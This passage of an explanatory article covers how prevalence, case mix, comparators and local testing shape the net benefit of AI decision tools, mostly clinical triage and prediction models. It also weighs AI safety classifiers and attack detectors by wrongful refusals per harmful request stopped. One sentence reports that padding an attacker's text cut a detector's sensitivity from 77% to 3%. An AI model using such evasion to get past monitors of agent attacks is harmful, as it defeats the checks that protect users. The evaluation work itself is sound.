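Reweighting also magnifies any uncertainty about false positives. If the illustrative detector's 99% specificity came from ten false positives among 1,000 harmless requests, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The 105 wrongful refusals per stopped request could then be as few as 50 or as many as 190. Another of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but if one session in 10,000 is an attack, it could still be that only about 2% of its alerts are right. Tests for rare harms therefore need many harmless cases, which are easier to collect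 than harmful ones.

If a tool outputs probabilities, a change in prevalence makes them wrong too. The correction multiplies each case's odds by the new prevalence odds divided by the old ones. A message correctly rated at 10% in the first clinic would have a 2.1% chance of being urgent in the second. A nurse there with a 10% threshold should open only messages that the uncorrected system rates at about 37% or more. The system might be worth having after all with that stricter cut-off, but a system that gives only a yes or no can't be adjusted in this way.

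### When the cases themselves change

These calculations all assume that only prevalence differs between the two clinics, so urgent messages are similar at both, and so are non-urgent ones. Machine learning researchers call this kind of change label shift. Flores and colleagues simplify further by assuming that prevalence is the same in testing and in use. Millard and colleagues make the same assumption, and consider it reasonable when, for example, a model trained on British health records is used in the same setting.

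Medical textbooks often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them stable "for all intents and purposes", but notes that they can vary with the population. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* says this variation is widespread and sometimes large enough to affect clinical practice. It cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. One likely reason is that a sicker population also has more people just short of the diagnosis, who are hard to tell from true cases.

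At the second clinic, an effect of that size would raise the AI system's specificity from 90% to 92% at most, leaving net benefit still slightly below zero. But differences between groups of patients can be much larger. *The spectrum effect* also reports on an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, a positive result was 17 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, but above 140 it was only 3.8 times as common. At a threshold of 10%, the test would have a higher net benefit than acting on none above a prevalence of 0.7% in the first group and 2.8% in the second.

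Case-mix shift is a change in the kinds of case within each class. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam set and 26% from a much harder one. At the illustrative prevalence and sensitivity, these rates mean about 160 and 2,700 wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped. Exam questions aren't real traffic, but the ratio for a service used by professional chemists should be closer to the second figure.

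Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect with prevalence held at 2%. Their simple detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 11.7% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A security team with a 10% threshold would be better off using the detector in the first case and worse off in the second. Reweighting can handle this too, if the test results include a false-positive rate for each kind of case and the team knows its own mix.

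A simple correction doesn't work when the signs of an attack change meaning between datasets. In the synthetic sessions on which Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors, short tool outputs were a sign of attack. In recorded runs from another benchmark, attacked sessions had slightly longer outputs than harmless ones. The simple detector flagged 22.5% of the attacked sessions in those runs and 22.4% of the harmless ones. Because these rates are so close, the two break-even limits almost coincide, and the detector helps at practically no prevalence.

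### When people react to the tool

Deploying a tool can change the prevalence it faces. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful before a company installs the illustrative detector, and that most attackers then give up, leaving one in 10,000. A smaller share of the detector's flags are now correct, although it prevents more harm. In a million requests, 1,000 harmful ones would have succeeded without the detector, and only five succeed with it. The detector has therefore prevented 995 harmful requests and caused 9,999 wrongful refusals, or about ten for each one prevented. Counting only the 95 harmful requests it flags would put that figure at about 105. The right comparator is the traffic the company would have had without the detector, which can't be measured from current traffic.

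Harmless users may leave too. If biologists grow tired of being sent to a weaker model and stop asking, there will be fewer wrongful blocks, and a larger share of the remaining flags will be correct. The biologists are no better off, so anyone who judges the safeguard by its current flags will overrate it.

Determined attackers are more likely than other attackers to change their methods. Anthropic warns that attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and Cunningham and colleagues note that adversaries typically find ways around defences that used to work. These changes lower a detector's sensitivity, so reweighting old test results won't correct for them. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's text, the simple detector's sensitivity fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still succeed against an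 agent.

Patients adapt for more innocent reasons. Those who learn that mentioning chest pain gets a reply within minutes may mention it more often, which would make the phrase a weaker sign of urgency. Others may write about emergencies they would once have phoned about, which would raise prevalence.

### Estimating prevalence locally

*Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis, recommends that testing policies address the disease and population of each setting. A clinic can start by having a nurse read a random sample of its messages. If 25 out of 500 are urgent, prevalence is probably between 3% and 7%. That is precise enough because the whole interval lies between the break-even limits of 1.4% and 33.3%. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests, a sample of 500 would usually contain no cases.

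The share of cases flagged also carries information about prevalence, if sensitivity and specificity are known:

π = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first clinic's system flags 13.5% of messages, which gives an estimated prevalence of (0.135 − 0.10)/0.70, or 5%. If the share flagged fell below about 11%, prevalence would be under the lower limit and the clinic should reconsider the system. However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If specificity were 88% instead of 90%, the same 13.5% would imply a prevalence of only 2.2%. The method does not work for rare harms, because the illustrative detector would flag 1.0% of requests whether one in 10,000 was harmful or none was.

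Reviewing the flagged cases is a better way to estimate prevalence. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows that positive predictive value times the share flagged equals sensitivity times prevalence. If reviewers find 95 harmful requests among the flags from a million requests, and sensitivity is 95%, there were about 100 harmful requests in all. But if the detector misses half of all attacks because they are of a new kind, there were 190, and reviewing the flags would not reveal the other 95. The estimate also depends on how harmful requests are defined. OpenAI cautions that its own estimates may change materially as it refines its categories and methods and as users' behaviour changes.

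A company may not need to know the prevalence to decide whether using a detector is better than having none. It can run the detector on live traffic without acting on the flags, and have people check a sample of them. If the share of correct flags exceeds t, blocking the flagged cases is better than doing nothing. To compare the detector with blocking every case, the company also needs to check a sample of unflagged cases. It should repeat the check after launch, once users and attackers have had time to react to being blocked.

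## Comparing the AI system with current practice

Few clinics open every message immediately or leave all of them in the queue. Suppose that at the first clinic, where 5% of messages are urgent, a receptionist already skims messages as they arrive and passes some to the nurse. An AI system could have a higher net benefit than both defaults but a lower one than the receptionist, in which case switching to it would leave the clinic worse off.

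Vickers and colleagues advise decision-makers to start by listing all the reasonable options, of which the two defaults are only the simplest. Their 2019 guide uses a hypothetical prostate cancer model to show how much the choice of comparator matters. The model avoids the equivalent of 39 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men when compared with doing a biopsy on every man who has a raised blood marker, but only five when compared with an existing diagnostic test. A urologist who already uses that test should base the decision on the second comparison.

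### Incremental net benefit

Incremental net benefit is the net benefit of the workflow with the AI system minus the net benefit of the comparator, for the same cases and at the same threshold. Write TP and FP for the counts with the AI system, and TP′ and FP′ for the counts under current practice:

ΔNB = (TP − TP′)/n − (FP − FP′)/n × t/(1 − t)

Suppose that in every 1,000 messages the receptionist catches 30 of the 50 urgent ones and raises 30 false alarms. At a 10% threshold, her net benefit is 0.030 − 0.030 × 1/9, or 0.0267, and the AI system's is 0.0294. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.0028. The system's benefit over the receptionist is therefore equivalent to catching about three more urgent messages per 1,000, compared with 29 when the alternative is to do nothing.

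Comparing the system with the receptionist also narrows the range of thresholds at which the clinic should want it. The system catches ten more urgent messages than the receptionist but raises 65 more false alarms, so it is better only if t/(1 − t) is below 10/65, which means a threshold below 13.3%. Against the two defaults, it was the best option up to 29.6%, so a nurse with a 20% threshold should prefer the system to either default but keep the receptionist over the system.

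A licence fee is also harder to justify when the alternative is the receptionist's skimming. With an unsorted queue as the alternative, one catch had to be worth the cost of processing 34 messages. It now has to be worth the cost of processing 360, or $72 at 20 cents a message. The receptionist's time also costs money, so if she stops skimming, the clinic should count only the difference between the cost of the system and the cost of her time.

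Messages that both the system and the receptionist flag, or that neither does, cancel out of the formula. To estimate incremental net benefit, the clinic therefore only has to find out the truth about the messages on which they disagree. Suppose these are the disagreements in 1,000 messages:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI system flags it | 14 | 86 |
| Only the receptionist flags it | 4 | 21 |

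That makes 125 messages to check instead of 1,000. The receptionist has to sort them before she sees the system's flags, or else the comparison no longer shows what she would have done without it. (For many agentic tasks nobody has a record of what people would have done, so there is nothing to subtract.)

The clinic could also combine the two methods in the table instead of choosing between them. If the nurse opens every message that either method flags, she sees 44 urgent messages and 116 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.0311. At a 10% threshold, that is better than using either alone, provided the clinic has the resources to run both.

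### Beating the defaults and losing to usual care

The same thing can happen with real data. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, studied a planned alert system at two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec. The alerts would prompt doctors to ask patients who might die within a year whether they wanted to be resuscitated, and to record the answer. Taseen and Ethier simulated four models on 22,034 hospital stays and set each model to raise an alert for 10% of the stays. The patient died within a year in 3,773 of the stays, and doctors had recorded a preference in 69% of these 3,773 without any alerts.

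Taseen and Ethier based the exchange rate on what doctors had done. Doctors had recorded preferences in 2,599 stays where the patient died within the year and in 5,049 where the patient lived, or about 1.9 unneeded discussions for each timely one, which corresponds to a threshold of 34%. At this threshold, all four models beat both alerting for every stay and alerting for none, because the patient died within a year in 44% to 63% of stays with an alert and in only 12% to 14% of stays without one. But the hospitals would be adding the alerts to usual care, and many alerts were for patients whose preferences doctors had recorded anyway. Measured against usual care, net benefit was higher by 0.0099 with one model and 0.0020 with another, and lower by 0.0011 and 0.0025 with the other two.

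The threshold of 34% is probably too high. Doctors who act whenever the risk exceeds their threshold mostly act on risks well above it, so the average risk among the patients they chose is higher than the threshold. According to the published figures, all four models would beat usual care at thresholds below about 29%. Whether the two weaker models beat usual care therefore depends on the easily disputed assumption that the threshold is 34%.

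The differences between the two hospitals don't depend on the exchange rate. The best model had an AUC of 0.85 at both. At one hospital, it took 4.4 alerts to reach one more dying patient than usual care did. At the other it took 11, because doctors there already recorded patients' preferences more often. The simplest model had an AUC of 0.77 at both hospitals, but it took 8.8 alerts at the first and 114 at the second, where only four of its 456 simulated alerts identified a dying patient with no recorded preference.

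Sometimes the comparator is an older model. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two language models, Qwen-2 and Llama-3, with SWEDEHEART-AI, a conventional neural network that predicts death within a year of a heart attack from 21 facts about the patient. The test used data from 2,758 American patients who left hospital alive, 17.2% of whom died within the year. The language models took each patient's discharge notes as input and gave a probability of death from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

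| At a 15% threshold | Net benefit per 1,000 patients | Gain over acting on all |
|---|---|---|
| SWEDEHEART-AI | 39.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3 | 26.2 | 0.1 |
| Act on all | 26.1 | 0 |

Using either language model would give a hospital almost exactly the same net benefit as treating every patient as high-risk. A hospital that already had SWEDEHEART-AI would lose the equivalent of about 13 true positives per 1,000 patients by switching to either language model. Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for Finley's forecasts. At the cut-offs that Shi and colleagues chose, Llama-3 had the highest accuracy of the three models (81%) but missed 89% of the deaths.

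This is weak evidence about current language models. The two tested were released in 2024, in versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters that ran on a laptop, and nobody had trained them for the task. SWEDEHEART-AI was also not a strong model to compare them with, since it predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred and was no better than treating nobody above a threshold of about 19%. Shi and colleagues didn't ask what the patients' own doctors would have predicted, so the study can't show whether any of the three models would improve on current practice.

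Elsewhere in medicine, gains over an established method also tend to be small. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, reports that few studies in the field draw decision curves. In a comparison on a large national database, machine learning had only a modest advantage over the standard risk score. *Pituitary volume as a permissive morphological threshold for hypothalamic-pituitary-gonadal axis activation* adds a measurement of the pituitary gland to an existing model of whether a child's puberty hormones have switched on. The existing model already beat both defaults by a wide margin. Adding the measurement changed net benefit by between −0.0022 and +0.0212 across six thresholds, and the researchers could not rule out a gain of zero at any of them.

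### What 13 models added to radiologists' reports

In radiology, AI models are usually proposed for reading scans alongside the radiologist, so the comparator is the radiologist's own report. David Larson, Jason Poff and colleagues made this comparison for a large radiology practice before deployment, evaluating 13 models from the company Aidoc on 88,645 examinations and 12 tasks, such as spotting bleeding in the skull. Hall (2026) interviewed Larson and Poff about the work in *Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology*. The models generally had higher sensitivity than the radiologists but lower positive predictive value.

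The researchers' main measure of improvement was the enhanced detection rate, which is based on cases that the AI model found and the radiologist missed. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement from five professional societies, divides the number of these cases by the number of reports that mention the condition. It describes the result as the improvement that an optimal combination of radiologist and AI could reach, which is an upper limit because real radiologists will reject some correct flags. The relative rates for Aidoc's models ranged from 4.5% to 60.5%, so some offered far more help than others.

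False alarms should also be weighed against the detections that the model adds to current practice. Hall's second interview gives the example of a model for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The model had a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 98.9%, but only 0.3% of the examinations showed a dissection, so only 21.1% of its flags were correct, or about four false alarms for each correct flag. The researchers also calculated a "gain-to-pain ratio" of 0.03, which compares extra detections with false positives. If the ratio is the first divided by the second, there were about 33 false alarms for each dissection that the radiologist would have missed. The model would be better than having no reader at any threshold below 21%, but would improve on the radiologist only at thresholds below about 3%.

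A threshold below 3% may be reasonable here, because checking a scan again takes little time and an untreated dissection can kill within hours. Larson is concerned that radiologists who see many false alarms will stop trusting the model. Net benefit calculated from the flags alone would not reflect that loss of trust.

The researchers did not calculate net benefit. Four radiologists rated each task by how tedious it is, how likely a radiologist is to miss the finding and how much a miss could matter. They combined these ratings with the detection figures to predict each model's value. In a survey after deployment, radiologists who used the models agreed with the predictions for ten of the 12 tasks. Only 54 of the 125 surveyed replied, and they reported how useful they found the models, which may differ from how much patients benefited.

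Poff told Hall that he often got a good sense of a model from 10 to 20 real cases, particularly those where the AI and the radiologist disagreed. These disagreements determine incremental net benefit, but 20 of them are too few to estimate it with any precision.

### When staff don't act on the flags

The message system's gain of 0.0028 over the receptionist assumes that the nurse opens every message it flags. Suppose the clinic drops the receptionist's sorting, and the nurse, tired of false alarms, opens only 85% of the flagged messages, more or less at random. She sees 34 urgent messages and 81 false alarms, and net benefit falls to 0.0250, which is 0.0016 less than the receptionist achieved. The nurse would have to open about 91% of the flagged messages for the system to match the receptionist.

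The result depends on which flagged messages she skips. If she opens 85% of them, she skips about 20 per 1,000 messages, and about six of those will be urgent if she chooses at random. If she can tell from the subject line which flags look mistaken, and no more than four of the 20 she skips are urgent, the system still does better than the receptionist. If none are urgent, it does better than if she had opened every flagged message.

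The loss in this example also depends on the receptionist having stopped passing messages to the nurse. If she continues, and the nurse opens everything the receptionist passes to her but only half of what the system adds, the clinic still gains 0.0022 in net benefit. When the nurse skips one of the system's flags, the message stays where it would have been without the system. However, the receptionist may become less careful because she expects the system to catch whatever she misses.

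Hospital staff often follow far fewer than 85% of alerts. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* reports on a system that advised staff how to set ventilators for patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Staff followed 48% of its recommendations overall. They followed 65% for patients already on the hospital's computerised ventilator protocol, but only 14% when the alert urged them to start using the protocol. An average can therefore make a tool look more effective than it is, if staff mostly follow the advice that requires little change in what they do.

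Doctors don't always act on an AI system's advice, even when it is correct. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a simulation in which emergency doctors read chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and then saw the AI's reading, which was correct in every case. After the AI's alert, the doctors ordered a CT scan in about two thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed. Using the AI's sensitivity in the net benefit formula would count all of those cases as true positives. The doctors never saw a wrong reading, so the study can't show how often they would have followed one.

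For a realistic forecast, a team should estimate how often staff will act on flags they would not have raised themselves, with one rate for correct flags and another for false alarms. It can then multiply the extra true positives by the first rate and the extra false positives by the second before calculating incremental net benefit.

### Trials of AI advice in use

A randomised trial avoids these assumptions because it measures what happens to patients when staff have the tool and when they don't. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran one at 16 clinics in Kenya belonging to the company Penda Health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from a language model. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

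Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the AI and for 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. But after adjustment for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the plausible effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the AI.

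The clinicians' responses may partly explain why notes were better but outcomes were unchanged. The experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged its output mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

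Penda had already made the tool harder to overlook. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a version that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and gave advice when the clinician clicked a button. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits. In the trial, the advice appeared automatically as clinicians wrote their notes.

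The trial also could not have detected a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which finding a modest difference in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. A gain of three per 1,000, like the message clinic's, could go undetected in a trial of more than 9,000 people, yet it might well be worth having at a cost of four cents a patient.

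Other results are mixed. Emily Ambinder and colleagues found no significant change in cancer detection or recall when radiologists working alone used an AI tool to read mammograms, as Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found a clear difference between AI built into hospital routines and AI that only issued passive alerts. It includes a study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. In another study, of 20,506 patients, prompts based on a machine learning model raised the share with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. Those prompts had much the same purpose as the alerts in Quebec, but usual care in this study left far more room for improvement.

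Little is known about whether net benefit on stored data would have predicted any of these results. The Kenyan trial is a poor test because the model gives free-form advice on every sort of complaint, so there is no single condition for which to count true and false positives. For many other tools, nobody has measured the outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the models that do well on past records have been tested for their effect on care. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found 11 studies of such systems in use, only five of which reported results for patients.

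One older trial shows how a forecast from stored data could go badly wrong. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial involving CA-125, a blood protein that often rises before ovarian cancer returns. Some women started treatment as soon as their CA-125 rose, while others waited for symptoms or other clinical signs of relapse. The women treated earlier lived no longer, yet a net benefit calculation would have counted each relapse caught early as a true positive worth 1.

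## Deploying everywhere, nowhere, or after a local test

Suppose a company owns 20 clinics and is thinking of installing the message system in all of them. Compared with an unsorted queue, the system has a net benefit of 0.029 at clinics where 5% of messages are urgent and −0.003 at clinics where 1% are. The company doesn't know which clinics are which. It could install the system everywhere, install it nowhere, or test it at each clinic and keep it where the results are good. *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI* (Mikkelsen, 2026) works out when each choice makes sense.

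### The deployment threshold

Let p be the probability that a site benefits, b the size of the benefit at a site that does, and h the size of the harm at a site that doesn't. The average effect of deploying everywhere is:

p × b − (1 − p) × h

Mikkelsen converts this into money with two more quantities. K is the cost of deploying the tool. M, the value exposed, is what one unit of effect is worth in money, so it is large when a tool influences many important decisions. Deploying beats not deploying when:

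M × [p × b − (1 − p) × h] − K > 0

Dividing by M and solving for p gives the deployment threshold:

p* = (h + K/M) / (b + h)

When the cost is negligible compared with the value at stake, p* reduces to h/(b + h), which has the same form as the nurse's threshold, t = H/(H + B). But t is a probability that a message is urgent, whereas p* is a probability that a clinic benefits. The figures of 0.029 and −0.003 already take the nurse's 10% threshold into account.

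If the system costs nothing to run, the deployment threshold is 0.003/(0.029 + 0.003), or about 9%. The company should install the system everywhere if it expects at least two of its 20 clinics to have as many urgent messages as the first clinic. If running the system costs the equivalent of 0.01 true positives per message, K/M is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 40%, or about eight clinics.

The formula assumes that a unit of benefit is worth as much as a unit of harm. That is reasonable for net benefit, which already puts both on one scale, but not for a technical score. Mikkelsen therefore gives a second version, in which benefit has a value of M_ben per unit, harm has a value of M_harm, and r is M_ben divided by M_harm:

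p* = (h + K/M_harm) / (r × b + h)

### A correction that helps some search systems and harms others

Mikkelsen's worked case is a correction to the search step in AI systems that answer questions from patient records. An embedding model turns each document and query into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the search returns the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. With some models, all the vectors point in almost the same direction, so the search barely distinguishes one document from another. The correction, called whitening, spreads the vectors out without retraining the model.

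Mikkelsen's earlier *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (2026) tested whitening on 13 configurations of 11 models, using three collections of 100 clinical documents and two styles of query. Whitening generally helped models not trained for search and harmed those whose training had already spread their vectors out. The paper measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each query of 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten.

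For the threshold, Mikkelsen sorted the configurations by their measured results. Six benefited, by 0.0757 on average, and seven were harmed, by 0.0766. Ignoring cost:

p* = 0.0766 / (0.0757 + 0.0766) = 0.50

A hospital group should therefore apply the correction everywhere only if at least half of its systems are likely to benefit. Mikkelsen estimates K at €1,468 over five years and M at €344 million, for a hospital group making 133,000 searches a year. Three of the inputs to M have no published source: how much decisions improve with better search, how often staff act on the results, and how often acting on a wrong result harms a patient. This matters little here, because M would have to be below about €1 million before the cost moved the threshold by even one percentage point. Guesses like these could determine whether to deploy a tool that is expensive to install or supervise.

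Technical choices affected the threshold far more. Whitening has a setting that limits how strongly it stretches the vectors, and the threshold ranged from 32% to 70% across the six values tested. One configuration had an average effect so close to zero that it was debatable which group it belonged in, and moving the dividing line between the groups gave thresholds from 35% to 58%.

The ratio r, which is the value of a unit of benefit divided by that of a unit of harm, mattered most. The threshold is 80% if r is 0.25, 67% if it is 0.5, 34% if it is 2 and 20% if it is 4. Nobody has measured r, but there is some reason to think it is below 1. On notes from two hospitals, the configurations that the correction was expected to make worse scored between 0.49 and 0.86 without it, and those it was expected to improve scored between 0.05 and 0.45. Doctors presumably rely more on a search that works,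 so making it worse would do more harm, while a search that improves from very bad to bad may still be useless. Mikkelsen accepts that replacing the worst models could make more sense than correcting them.

The 50% threshold shouldn't guide decisions about other tools. It comes from a single author's study of one technical correction, and the study didn't follow up any patients. Mikkelsen also chose the 13 configurations by hand, so they aren't a random sample of the systems that hospitals use, and the threshold has no confidence interval. The formula is more widely useful, but only for tools that help some sites and harm others. If every site gains, only the cost has to be weighed against the benefit. When Mikkelsen repeated a published experiment on searching computer code, one model did worse with whitening under weak limits on the stretching, but none did under stronger limits.

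### Why published descriptions couldn't supply p

A hospital that wants to use the threshold also needs an estimate of p. Mikkelsen looked for one in the published descriptions of 55 clinical search systems from two systematic reviews. Nobody had tested any of the 55 with the correction.

The descriptions also had too little detail to predict what would happen. Of the 55 systems, 27 used commercial embedding services that don't disclose how their vectors are arranged. None of the papers reported the system's pooling method, which is how it combines the vectors for separate words into one for the whole document. Without further assumptions, p could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that models trained for search don't benefit narrows the range to between 2% and 56%, which still includes the threshold. Relying on the vendors' marketing claims about their own services narrows it to between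 2% and 7%, and a hospital that did so would not deploy the correction everywhere.

Knowing the name of the model isn't always enough either. With E5-Mistral-7B, the correction raised the search score by 0.076 on short sections of hospital notes but lowered it by 0.122 on whole notes. The model's uncorrected search was about five times better on whole notes, so it no longer needed the correction. A second configuration used the same model with different pooling and without the recommended instruction before each query. On whole notes, the correction had opposite effects on the two configurations in three of four comparisons.

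Even so, Mikkelsen's results suggest that benefit and harm are more predictable than the gap in the literature implies. Before the hospital tests, each configuration had a label, "benefit" or "harm", based on how its model worked. The labels were right in all 52 comparisons on short sections from the two hospitals, and in 47 on whole notes. A hospital that knows exactly which model it runs, and how, may therefore start with a p far above or below 50%. The hospitals that can't are mostly those that buy a service whose workings the vendor keeps secret.

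### Testing each site first

A local test treats the site as a doctor treats a patient. The hospital applies the correction to a sample of its own documents, measures whether search improves, and adopts the correction only if it does. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it approves the correction at a site that would benefit, and its specificity is the chance that it rejects the correction at a site that would be harmed. The average effect of testing and then deploying is:

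p × sensitivity × b − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × h

If the costs are negligible, this is positive when p is above:

(1 − specificity) × h / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × h]

Below that probability, harmed sites outnumber the others by so much that the test's mistakes cancel out its successes. Mikkelsen estimated the test's accuracy from how much each configuration's results varied across the six combinations of document collection and query style. The minimum probability falls as a site tests more combinations. The last column below uses the break-even formula for acting on all cases, with sites in place of messages.

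| Conditions tested | Sensitivity | Specificity | Test if p is at least | Deploy everywhere if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 82% | 21.0% | 73% |
| 2 | 74% | 89% | 13.6% | 78% |
| 4 | 80% | 93% | 8.6% | 83% |
| 6 | 84% | 94% | 7.1% | 86% |

With one condition, a hospital group should deploy nowhere if p is below 21%, test each site if p is between 21% and 73%, and deploy everywhere without testing if p is above 73%. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for ordering a medical test divide the choices in the same way. Above 73%, testing does more harm by excluding sites that would benefit than good by protecting the rest.

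A better test widens the middle range, but these estimates depend heavily on how one borderline configuration is classified. Moving it from the harmed group to the benefited group lowers the minimum for six conditions from 7.1% to 0.7%.

Testing under several conditions doesn't help if each test uses too few documents. Mikkelsen took samples of different sizes from 100 documents at each of the two hospitals, repeated the test 500 times for each configuration, and checked whether it gave the same result as testing on all 100.

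| Documents in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.1% | 32.8% |
| 20 | 86.2% | 56.8% |
| 30 | 93.0% | 69.6% |
| 50 | 97.9% | 86.2% |
| 75 | 99.5% | 97.4% |

With ten documents, the correction passes the test in 69% of cases where it helps and 67% of cases where it harms, so a pass is almost no evidence that it helps. At the effect sizes measured in these hospitals, a site would need a p of about 41% to justify deploying after such a test, compared with 42% without one. With 75 documents, it would need only 1.8%. A small test could easily be worse than no test if passing it made the hospital more confident.

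The poor result probably reflects the kind of tool as well as the sample size. Whitening has to estimate from the documents how the vectors are spread, and ten documents are too few to do this for vectors with 768 dimensions. A tool that needs no local fitting might do better with ten. The result for 75 documents looks better than it should because each sample contained three quarters of the documents that supplied the "right" answer, so the two were bound to agree most of the time. Mikkelsen doesn't recommend 75 as a minimum.

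The company with 20 clinics could run a local test simply by having a nurse read 500 messages at each. That would be enough to decide whether to deploy the system at a clinic like the first. At a clinic like the second, the nurse would find about five urgent messages, which is compatible with a prevalence anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. That range includes the system's break-even point of 1.4%, so the company would have to either accept a likely but unproven answer or pay for more reading.

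### Estimating p from many sites

When enough sites have tested a tool, we can estimate p from their results instead of guessing. The method in *Assessing the clinical utility of tests and prediction models in diverse settings* (Wynants, Riley and colleagues, 2018) combines each centre's sensitivity, specificity and prevalence to estimate how much net benefit varies between centres, and from that the probability that the tool would be useful at a new one.

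*Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and to an older score, the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), using results from 26 centres on 5,020 women who later had surgery. At a threshold of 10%, which means doctors would accept ten referrals to find one cancer, ADNEX had a 96% chance of beating both referring every woman and referring none at a new centre, compared with 15% for the RMI. The RMI at its usual cut-off found only 61% of the cancers, and at this threshold referring every woman is usually better than missing that many.

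These probabilities can be used directly in the deployment threshold. With a p of 96%, ADNEX is worth deploying everywhere unless the average harm at centres where it does harm is more than 24 times the average benefit at centres where it helps. The RMI would be worth deploying everywhere only if the average benefit at the few centres where it helps were nearly six times the average harm at the others. For women managed with or without surgery, the probabilities were 99% for ADNEX and 58% for the RMI, so the RMI can be unlikely to help in one group of patients and about as likely to help as to harm in another.

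The estimates apply to a new centre only if it resembles those already studied. Eight of the 11 studies in the review took place in cancer centres, and none only in ordinary hospitals. Barreñada and colleagues also rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, although the largest, which they considered sound, gave similar results. Few AI tools have even this much evidence.

### How much evidence is enough

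In the clinic's comparison on 1,000 messages, the AI system's net benefit was 0.0028 higher than the receptionist's. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −0.006 to 0.011, so even after this test at a single site, she may well be better than the system.

Vickers and colleagues' example of the two buses suggests that the clinic should switch anyway. Keeping the receptionist is also a decision, and on the evidence so far it is more likely than switching to be wrong. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) separates an "adoption decision" from a "research decision". A hospital should adopt the option with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that estimate is, and consider the uncertainty when deciding whether to collect more data.

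If the clinic required a statistically significant result, it would keep the option that is probably worse until it finished a large test. If the system's true advantage is 0.0028, the clinic would need to compare the two methods on about 20,000 messages to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The methods disagree on 125 messages per thousand, so somebody would have to check about 2,500 messages.

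Researchers can estimate how much net benefit is lost because of uncertainty. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, meant to help doctors decide who should have more aggressive treatment. In 500 patients, at a threshold of 2%, the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone. They drew 10,000 random samples from the same 500 patients and compared the two strategies in each. The model had the higher net benefit in 75.9% of the samples. In the other 24.1%, a hospital would have lost net benefit by using the model instead of treating everyone.

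Averaged over all 10,000 samples, that loss was 0.0005. This average is called the expected value of perfect information because it is what a hospital could expect to gain, per decision, from learning the truth before choosing. The United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so the expected loss from uncertainty would be equivalent to 400 true positives annually. Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that doctors should use the model for now and that a further study is justified.

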